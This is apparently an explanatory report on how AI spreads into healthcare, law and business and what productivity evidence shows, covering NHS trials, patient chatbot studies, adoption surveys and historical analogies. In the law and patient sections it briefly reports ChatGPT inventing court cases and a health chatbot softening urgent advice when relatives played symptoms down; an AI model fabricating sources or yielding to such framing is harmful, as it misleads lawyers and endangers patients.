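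NHS England checked suppliers centrally, and groups of trusts chose tools together and exchanged documents. But the trusts used different software for storing and reporting scans, so engineers often had to connect the same tool separately in each trust. One group that had already standardised its software avoided this. Trusts also had their own safety and privacy forms, and many wouldn't accept another trust's version. Some approvals waited for committees that rarely met.

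The experience of Penda and the NHS suggests roughly this division:

| Step | What a second organisation can reuse | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the task | Evidence about which uses worked | Finding its own errors and delays |
| Connecting records and software | The connection, if both use the same software | Adapting it to different systems |
| Setting permissions | Supplier checks and draft documents | Contracts and local approvals |
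| Testing | Methods, such as shadow mode | Running the tool on its own cases |
| Redesigning the routine | Examples of what went wrong elsewhere | Changing when and how its staff do things |
| Training | Course material | Teaching and coaching its own staff |
| Assigning responsibility | The profession's rules | Deciding who reviews what |
| Monitoring | Measures and alert designs | Collecting data and acting on problems |

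Organisations can reuse the model and much of the code, but mostly not the decisions about another organisation's patients, staff and rules. More can be reused when organisations use the same software or when one authority can approve a tool for all of them.

### Radiology's long experience

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. A decade later, demand for radiologists is still growing, and their average US salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

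Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises a September 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, reports that only 48% of radiologists used AI, even though US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Some models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they moved to a different hospital, which is a good reason to test them locally. Radiologists spent just 36% of their time interpreting images, so a tool that halved that time would free only 18% of their working day.

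A faster reading may also do little for the patient. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays in five NHS trusts. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the median time until a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

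The 13 hours saved are only about 1% of 46 days. Patients still had to wait for a more detailed scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The NHS aims to do that scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but hospitals met this target only 477 times during the trial. The researchers recommend redesigning the whole process so that a suspicious X-ray automatically triggers the next steps.

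AI can even give radiologists more work. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and specialists did 28,000 reviews of these disagreements. Some of this extra work might be worthwhile. In 53 cancer cases, the AI had flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), a radiologist outside the trial said he has to make more decisions every day because of AI, and complained about false alarms.

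In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI to identify features on scans in 2025, but this had done little to reduce their staff's workload. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, drafting reports was the use most likely to help, but only 24% of departments noticed a reduction from it. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* lists two other text tasks, summarising research and writing clinical notes, as US doctors' most common uses of AI. A doctor can correct a draft before it affects anyone, and a summary of published research needs no connection to a hospital's records.

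Legal liability also limits the savings. Medical Brief explains that in the United States a licensed doctor has to approve an AI tool's findings, so the radiologist, not the company, is legally liable. A radiologist who could lose a lawsuit over a missed tumour has good reason to look at the whole image again. The company Oxipit has European clearance for a tool that reads some chest X-rays without a doctor, which could save much more time but raises the question of who is liable for its mistakes.

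### What happens without a professional

In clinics and hospitals, a professional decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, but patients who consult a chatbot at home have to do both themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received a medical scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, while the others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

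Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than people without a chatbot. The two groups of people chose the right course of action about equally often.

Much of the information got lost in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats and found that 16 began with only some of the important symptoms, though in seven of those the person mentioned more later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all the conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. The models' advice could also depend on small changes in wording. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

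Current chatbots may be more helpful than those in the experiment, because newer models may ask better questions. But a more recent test suggests that the problem remains. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended only a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

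*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that AI models' impressive diagnostic results depend on cases that clinicians have already cleaned up. Doctors learn to ask about what a patient hasn't mentioned. In a classic study the paper cites, doctors who had only read the referral letter and questioned the patient reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. A hospital that replaces the clinician with a chatbot would lose the clinician's work of questioning patients and cleaning up cases, so it would need to test the chatbot with real patients.

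Simulated patients are not an adequate substitute for real ones in testing. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results barely predicted where the real ones would fail. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, wants health chatbots to be tested with diverse, real users, much as new medicines are tested in clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026).

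### Law

An early legal case shows why someone has to check a model's work. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending them when the court questioned whether they existed. Courts in many places have since punished lawyers for similar filings.

Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings that contained serious errors. The drafts had not gone through the usual review, and both judges withdrew the rulings. Preventing such errors takes a better routine as much as a better model. A program can look up every cited case in a database and flag those that don't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the argument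 is harder because someone has to read it, so a firm that buys such a program still has to make sure its lawyers read the cases.

Confidentiality makes permissions more complicated at a law firm than in most offices. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users type, and says a standard sentence in the client's contract isn't enough. A firm can avoid part of the problem by using a tool that doesn't learn from its data. But many corporate clients set their own limits on AI, so a firm may be allowed to use the same tool for one client and not for another.

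Hourly billing can also make a firm less eager to save time. Under the bar association's opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the hours worked. Suppose a memo used to take ten hours at $400 an hour, and AI cuts this to three hours, including checking. The firm's income from the memo falls from $4,000 to $1,200. The firm could charge a fixed price, but under the opinion, keeping the old price for much less work may be unreasonable. The client saves money right away, but the firm benefits only if it attracts more work or wins clients from slower competitors.

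Despite these obstacles, lawyers already use AI to search for cases, review large sets of documents and write first drafts. In these uses, there is an obvious point at which a lawyer can check the work before it reaches a court. People without lawyers can use a chatbot without asking a firm or a client for permission.

### Why software was easier

Before language models arrived, programmers already had much of what a deployment needs. Their work was text on a computer, and they had automated tests to check it. Version control records every change so programmers can undo it. An agent can work on a separate copy of the program, and its changes don't affect anyone until someone accepts them.

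Penda had to build rough equivalents of these tools. Its shadow mode let it observe the model without affecting patients, somewhat like a separate copy of a program. But Penda had no automated test for whether a treatment plan was right. It also couldn't undo a conversation with a patient, so advice was much less useful when it arrived after the officer had explained the plan. A law firm can edit a draft freely, but once it files the document, the judge and the other side will see any mistakes.

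Programmers also build their own tools. If an agent can't read a company's test results, a programmer who wants to use it may be able to write the missing connection that afternoon. A nurse or lawyer usually has to ask the IT department, which has to ask the supplier. Some software is still risky to change. An agent that deletes customers' data or causes a bank's payment system to fail can do damage that version control can't reverse, so companies restrict access to such systems much as a hospital would.

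### Engineers inside the client's firm

AI companies increasingly send engineers, known as forward deployed engineers, to do this work with their customers. They work inside the customer's organisation, find out how its staff do their jobs and build a system around the model. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new business for this purpose.

| | Anthropic's venture | OpenAI Deployment Company |
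|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 4, 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
| Initial money | $1.5 billion, as reported | More than $4 billion |
| Main partners | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs | 19 firms, led by the investor TPG |
| Control | A separate company with Anthropic staff in its team | OpenAI owns a majority and controls it |
| Customers | Mid-sized companies | Organisations with complex problems |

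The three lead partners in Anthropic's $1.5 billion venture committed about $300 million each and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026). That would leave around $450 million for other investors. The venture competes directly with large consulting firms, according to *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI instead made the consulting firms McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini investors in its own company.

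Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) uses the example of a group of doctors' practices. Engineers would sit down with clinicians and IT staff to find out where their time goes, then build tools for work such as clinical notes and insurers' approvals. Anthropic justifies the venture by arguing that mid-sized organisations could benefit from AI but lack the staff to install it themselves.

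OpenAI (2026) describes a similar process. Its engineers look for the most valuable uses, choose a few with the client's managers, and then connect the models to the client's data, tools and controls. To get started quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

The investors bring potential customers as well as money. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses, and Blackstone (2026) mentions hundreds of companies in its own group's network. An investor that owns several similar companies can pay to develop a system for one and then encourage the others to adopt it. Tomoro's 150 people couldn't serve 2,000 businesses individually, since each person would have more than 13 clients. OpenAI therefore needs to hire many more people or reuse much of what they build, and it seems to want both. The $4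 billion is partly for buying more firms, and OpenAI's job advertisement *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning work for individual clients into "repeatable patterns" and products.

### Could agents do the deployment themselves?

An agent that can use ordinary software might not need a special connection to it. It could open a hospital's records program, read the screen and click the same buttons as staff do. This would address one of the two main obstacles Wan and colleagues found, which is software that chatbots can't reach. It would help smaller organisations most, because they can't afford engineers to connect every program.

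Agents still had trouble with this kind of work on *HealthAdminBench* in April 2026, though newer models are probably better at it. But even a reliable agent would be too slow for some purposes if it had to click through several screens, such as advising Penda's officers, who needed advice within seconds.

Coding agents can also save money by writing the connections between programs. A model that could move all of Bun to another programming language should be able to connect a records system to an AI tool, provided it has access to both and a safe copy to test on. A permanent connection would also suit a clinic better than an agent that clicks buttons, because it would be faster.

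Neither approach removes the privacy obstacle, and an agent that uses the screen can make it worse. If it logs in with a doctor's account, it can see and change whatever the doctor can. The hospital may want to give the agent its own account, with permission to prepare prescriptions but not send them. Someone then has to set those limits and review what the agent does. An agent that acts also needs more testing than a tool that only advises, because a person may not have a chance to stop its mistakes.

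How much time agents can save in deployment depends on how much of the work is connecting software. Suppose a project takes 12 months, with three spent connecting systems and nine spent on contracts, approvals, testing and training. If agents connected the systems instantly, the project would still take nine months. Agents could also shorten some of the other steps, for example by filling in each trust's version of a safety form or by running the tool on thousands of old cases overnight. But a hospital's safety officer would still have to read the form and accept the risk, and clinical officers who ignore good warnings might ignore them no matter who wrote the software.

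Large investments in deployment engineers suggest that in May 2026 the AI companies didn't expect agents to make this work unnecessary soon. The companies may also want to win customers before their competitors do. If agents take over more of the engineering, the same 150 people could serve many more clients, and the scarce skill would be persuading a clinic or a law firm to change how it works.

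## How fast is use spreading, and does it show in productivity?

By mid-2026 about a fifth of US firms and half of US workers were using AI, though usually for only a small part of their work. Researchers have measured clear productivity gains on some tasks, but most executives report no effect on their firms so far, and economy-wide figures show little sign of one.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

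The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the round that ended on May 3, 2026, 19.8% had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 14% in retail, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. TechInformed reports a figure of just over 21% of firms for the second quarter, from a government working paper.

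Other surveys give much higher figures. Epoch AI surveyed employed adults in July, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar Gallup poll. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The highest figure, 86%, comes from people who had taken a Goldman Sachs course for small-business owners (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

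| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | May 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Employed US adults (Epoch AI) | July 2026 | At least partly for work, past seven days | About 43% |
| US workers (Gallup) | Second quarter of 2026 | Any use in their job | 52% |
| US executives | Published in 2026 | At least one of several AI technologies | 78% |
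| Former Goldman Sachs course participants | August 2026 | Any use in their business | 86% |

Part of the difference comes from counting firms instead of people. Most firms are tiny, and tiny firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. In an extreme example, if one firm has 255 employees, nine others have five each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 85% of employees work for a firm that does.

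Workers also use AI on their own initiative, sometimes in firms that haven't formally adopted it. Executives may count older kinds of machine learning that a Census respondent would ignore. Business owners who sign up for a Goldman Sachs course are probably more interested in new tools than most, yet only 15% of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Comparisons over time are difficult too, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used AI only to draft emails could answer no. It now asks about any business function. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Several surveys then suggested that growth had stalled. In one, the share of Americans using generative AI at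 work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Growth has since resumed, but firms don't seem to expect a sudden jump. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and such forecasts have been fairly accurate recently.

The headline figures also don't show how lightly most people use AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers ten common work tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software. But AI did all or nearly all of the task for only 10% of people who design software, and for less than 7% of people who do each of the other tasks. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

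### Consumers and revenue have moved faster

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. By March 2026, half of Americans had used an AI service in the previous week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026).

AI companies' revenue has grown faster still. Anthropic reports that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. In late 2025, Mint put the whole industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion a year by 2030 to justify its planned spending on infrastructure. Reaching that in five years would require revenue to grow by about 67% every year.

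Revenue from AI can grow quickly while the share of firms using it barely changes, because existing customers can buy far more. A programmer who used to ask a chatbot a few questions a day may now run several agents at once and use hundreds of times as many tokens. The Census Bureau counts the programmer's employer as one user in both cases.

### Gains on single tasks

The best-known evidence of a productivity gain comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. The assistant suggested replies while the workers chatted with customers. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting.

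Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. In an earlier version of the study, the average gain was 14%, and the least skilled agents gained 34%, according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026). The best agents gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it probably passed on to beginners what good agents already did.

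Experienced programmers got the opposite result in a trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. People's own estimates of the time AI saves them, including those in the surveys of workers, may therefore be unreliable.

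METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) gives these results, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

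METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, and between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

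Leaving out the tasks that developers hold back from a study can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit and 50% on those they hold back, and the held-back tasks would take up a quarter of their working hours without AI. The true saving is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50% = 15.5%, about four times the measured one. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

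The second trial also covers only the tools of late 2025. Gains on suitable programming tasks are almost certainly much larger with the models of late 2026, as the 11-day port of Bun suggests, but nobody has measured them as carefully.

Outside programming, most recent evidence comes from workers' own reports. In Epoch AI's July survey, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

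### Why most firms report no gain

In the survey of nearly 6,000 executives, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

A gain on one task shrinks when spread over a whole firm. If people use AI for 3% of their working hours and it saves a quarter of that time, the firm saves 0.75% of its working time. Executives would struggle to notice that amid the normal variation in business results. The firm also has to turn the saved time into something it can sell, and later delays can cancel out the saving, as happened with the faster chest X-ray reports in the NHS.

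The people who gain most from AI may also have jobs where it is least useful. A study of staff at the National Bank of Slovakia, described by the Washington Examiner, estimated in a simulation that moving people to the tasks where AI helped them most could raise output by more than 7%. Few firms have reorganised to that extent. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, thinks firms are held back by how much attention managers must give to changing how an organisation works. He doesn't think a lack of training is the obstacle, since anyone can learn to use ChatGPT.

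Firms that use AI more broadly perform better commercially, according to the Census Bureau working paper, but this may be because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Since November 2022, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth, according to payroll records from 25,000 US firms in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The most exposed occupations are those with many tasks that a language model could speed up. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, employment in these occupations should be falling.

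The difference is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations, or about 12% in total by April 2026, and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, or about 7% in total. Young software developers and customer service workers were among the hardest hit. The decline also tends to be worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they work on tasks with it.

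Researchers disagree about whether AI caused this. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in American firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no different in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. This is hard to explain if AI is doing the young workers' jobs, though staff may use AI without their employer's encouragement. An earlier version of the Danish study found that AI users saved about 3% of their working time, with no detectable effect on their pay or hours.

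Other explanations include remote work, which Lambert and Schindler think accounts for the decline in junior hiring. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, since unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, according to *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian article about a US working paper. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford report that the pattern they found remains when they account for interest rates and remote work and exclude the technology industry. AI probably explains some of the decline among young workers, but the Danish result makes it risky to attribute all of it to AI.

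### Freelancers lost the small jobs first

AI can spread quickly in freelance work because there is no organisation to change. A client can stop buying $200 logos without dismissing anyone or redesigning a department.

Ryan Stevens of Ramp, a company that handles other businesses' spending, used its records in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) to study whether firms were replacing labour with AI. According to *AI's First Substitution*, a summary of the study, freelance marketplaces' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI model providers' share rose from zero to nearly 3%. More than half of the businesses that had used freelancers in 2022 had stopped. However, the comparison starts a year before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole fall. AI spending also grew by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most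 of the growth must have gone to something other than replacing freelancers.

The marketplaces' own figures show a smaller decline. The total value of work on Upwork was $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 4% lower than a year earlier, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Upwork's chief executive said AI had reduced clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less. At Fiverr, which specialises in small jobs, the number of buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in a year, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373, which implies that total spending fell by about 18%.

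In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of how AI was changing demand for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours than other projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work as well as removing it, but other figures partly support that claim. At the current rate, AI-related work on Upwork amounts to roughly $330 million a year, about 9% of the platform's total.

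A more independent study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. In these categories, freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one. If AI brings weaker freelancers closer to the level of stronger ones, as it did in customer support, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good record.

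### The economy as a whole

Stanford's researchers also track 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three mild evidence and two strong evidence.

The share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers should approach 100% if machines take over most work. It is rising, but it was already rising long before language models. One mild sign is that computing equipment makes up a growing share of all business equipment, although that share has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, shows no break from its recent trend.

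"Transformation" here means explosive growth, with machines replacing labour so well that investment alone can sustain growth. AI could raise productivity by half a percentage point a year, which economists would consider very large, and still fall far short of that.

Some office industries may already be benefiting from AI. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, reports a Burning Glass Institute analysis of finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in these industries has fallen by about 2% since late 2022, while output has risen by about 16%. That means output per worker has risen by about 18%. The gain is hard to dismiss, but AI is only one possible cause. Many of these firms hired heavily after the pandemic and may have found they could do without some of the new staff.

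### Factories, tractors and unmeasured investment

Earlier technologies also took decades to raise productivity, and economists have worked out several reasons why.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

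A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Owners built on several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power each needed. At first, many owners only replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work, and switch off any that weren't in use. But the new layout required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

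Most firms today use AI somewhat like factories that replaced their steam engine with a single big electric motor but kept the old shafts. For example, a law firm might give each lawyer a chatbot but keep the same stages of drafting, review and billing.

Tractors spread slowly for a different reason. Daniel Gross of Harvard Business School used census data from 1910 to 1950 to show that farmers in the American Wheat Belt began buying tractors in the late 1910s, about two decades before those in the Corn Belt. Early tractors could pull a plough or a harvester, which was most of what a wheat farmer needed. But corn farmers also had to weed between the rows during the season, and an ordinary tractor would have crushed the plants. The Farmall, introduced in the 1920s, had the height and wheel spacing to drive between the rows. A corn farmer could then use one tractor for most jobs and sell the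 horses.

Electric motors were ready before factories were ready to use them, but much of the delay in adopting tractors was due to the machine itself and ended when a better one arrived. If AI is more like the tractor, new models could speed up its spread considerably by doing the last few tasks for which a firm still needs a person.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add another reason why successful investment can look like failure at first, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten have produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't record it as output. Later the ten return to production, and the new method raises output to $12 million. Measured productivity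 is now 20% higher than before the redesign. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on an investment that nobody recorded.

Statisticians measure labour productivity as Y/L, where Y is recorded output and L is labour, but the true figure is (Y + I)/L, where I is the value of unrecorded investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while I is growing quickly and too high when the investment pays off. After adjusting for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

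The J-curve makes flat productivity hard to interpret, because a firm that is investing wisely in AI and one that is wasting its money can have the same productivity figures for years. The theory would be more convincing for AI if productivity were already growing faster at firms that reorganised early than at other firms, but the available surveys can't establish whether it is.

### AI as a "normal technology"

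Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the same slow course. In a 2025 essay they argued that AI is a "normal technology", by which they mean one like electricity. They expect profound effects, but over decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, with two steps in the last:

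| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | Trials of how much a product helps | Unreliability |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People start to use the products | Surveys | Learning and safety |
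| Diffusion: adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

On this view, news of a better model concerns only the first row. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system can't remove them. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work AI can do, and that regulation often causes the delays that remain. In competitive fields, faster work may also bring no net benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage, and the court has more to read.

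They also object to treating access as use. OpenAI could give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. ChatGPT's growth also slowed after its first 100 million users, and it took roughly another year to gain the next 100 million.

Narayanan's slides include a rough calculation of AI's effect on labour productivity. Surveys suggested that people used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, productivity would rise by only 0.125% to 0.875%. The estimate is now old, but the method still explains how half of all workers can use AI while the effect on productivity stays small, since only 15% of US workers used it daily in the second quarter of 2026.

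### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

One reply is that software doesn't require new factories. A firm that has already connected a model to its records can switch to a better one in an afternoon, whereas a factory owner had to wait for the old building to wear out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access speeds up diffusion slightly, but think habits and organisations still take years to change.

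Their own example of thinking models partly supports the other side. Use of these models rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose a thinking model for harder questions without users having to learn anything. A product can sometimes remove the need for a new habit, whereas factories had to change their layout to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own installation, because coding agents can write the software that connects a model to a firm's systems. So far, demand for people who do this work has still grown. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that job advertisements for forward deployed engineers were up 5,230% in April 2026 from January 2025, though from a very low base. Even if agents eventually do most of the engineering, the contracts, approvals and coaching will still take time.

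New firms may be the most serious challenge to the slow forecast, because they don't have to persuade anyone to give up an old way of working. A new accounting firm could have agents prepare every set of accounts and employ only enough accountants to check and sign them. If it charged half the usual price, older firms would have to adapt or lose their clients. David noted that when factories adopted electricity, growing industries were the first to use the new layout, since they were building new plants anyway. The change still took decades, partly because new plants cost a great deal and took years to build, whereas an AI-run firm needs far less money to start.

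A new firm would still need licences, insurance and clients who trust it, and a new law firm has to satisfy the same judges as an old one. So new firms would probably spread first in work with few of these requirements, such as marketing, design and software, where freelancers are already losing small jobs.

Current statistics are poorly suited to spotting AI-run firms. The paper on the executive survey points out that its sample can't include jobs at firms that don't exist yet. Stanford's payroll data covers only firms that were in the sample for the full five years, so it leaves out every company founded after ChatGPT. If AI-run firms were starting to take business from older ones, these sources would at first show only that the older firms had stopped growing.

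## Would much more computing power close the gaps by itself?

More computing power alone would probably not close the gaps in most fields, although it has improved general models in nearly all of them. Its returns diminish, and many professions include steps that computers cannot speed up. The most serious counterargument is that AI may soon take over AI research and produce models that need far less preparation for each new field.

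### The case for computing power

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for relying on computing power in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had won by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them will never change, so the main way to improve a system seems to be building in what human experts know. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that a general method with more of it soon overtakes the hand-built system.

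In the 1990s, most computer chess researchers were trying to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls their dismay when Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search. General language models have since repeated the pattern in other fields. GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT within months, and a new general model raised OpenAI's legal scores more than special legal instructions did. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold in nine months. On this view, a simulated hospital in which models practise insurance forms will be useful for a while and then become obsolete, as the chess advice of the 1980s did.

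Computing power is also still growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure is higher because it also reflects chips' memory and the connections between them, which matter a great deal when a model works through long documents. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

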